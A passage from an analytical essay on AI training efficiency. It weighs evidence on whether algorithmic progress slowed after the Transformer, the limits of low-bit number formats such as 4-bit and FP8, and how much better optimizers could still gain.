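Measured growth gives this objection some support. Ho and colleagues (2024) tested for a change in the rate of progress around each year from 2016 to 2020 and found no slowdown after the Transformer. If anything, progress became slightly faster. However, the test could detect only large changes. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the advantage of Transformers over older networks kept growing with compute, so measured efficiency could rise steadily without a steady supply of inventions. In their reconstruction, one architectural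 change accounted for most of the gains over a decade. This is evidence that large surprises happen, but there have been too few to estimate their frequency.

The objection has already proved correct once for number formats, when 4-bit training worked within a year of Dettmers's claim that quantization had reached its limits. But 4-bit training was only modestly faster than FP8, and halving the bits again would bring a smaller speedup. To gain much more, developers would have to speed up the rest of the training step rather than find a shorter format.

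Optimizers have improved in modest steps. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the choice of optimizer made less than a factor of 2 difference, and they cite work in which well-tuned gradient descent came close to Adam. Later matrix-based methods also brought only small gains. This history gives no reason to expect a tenfold gain, but theory does not rule one out. An optimizer with a better scaling exponent would break the pattern because its advantage would grow with scale, though small experiments might show almost none of it.
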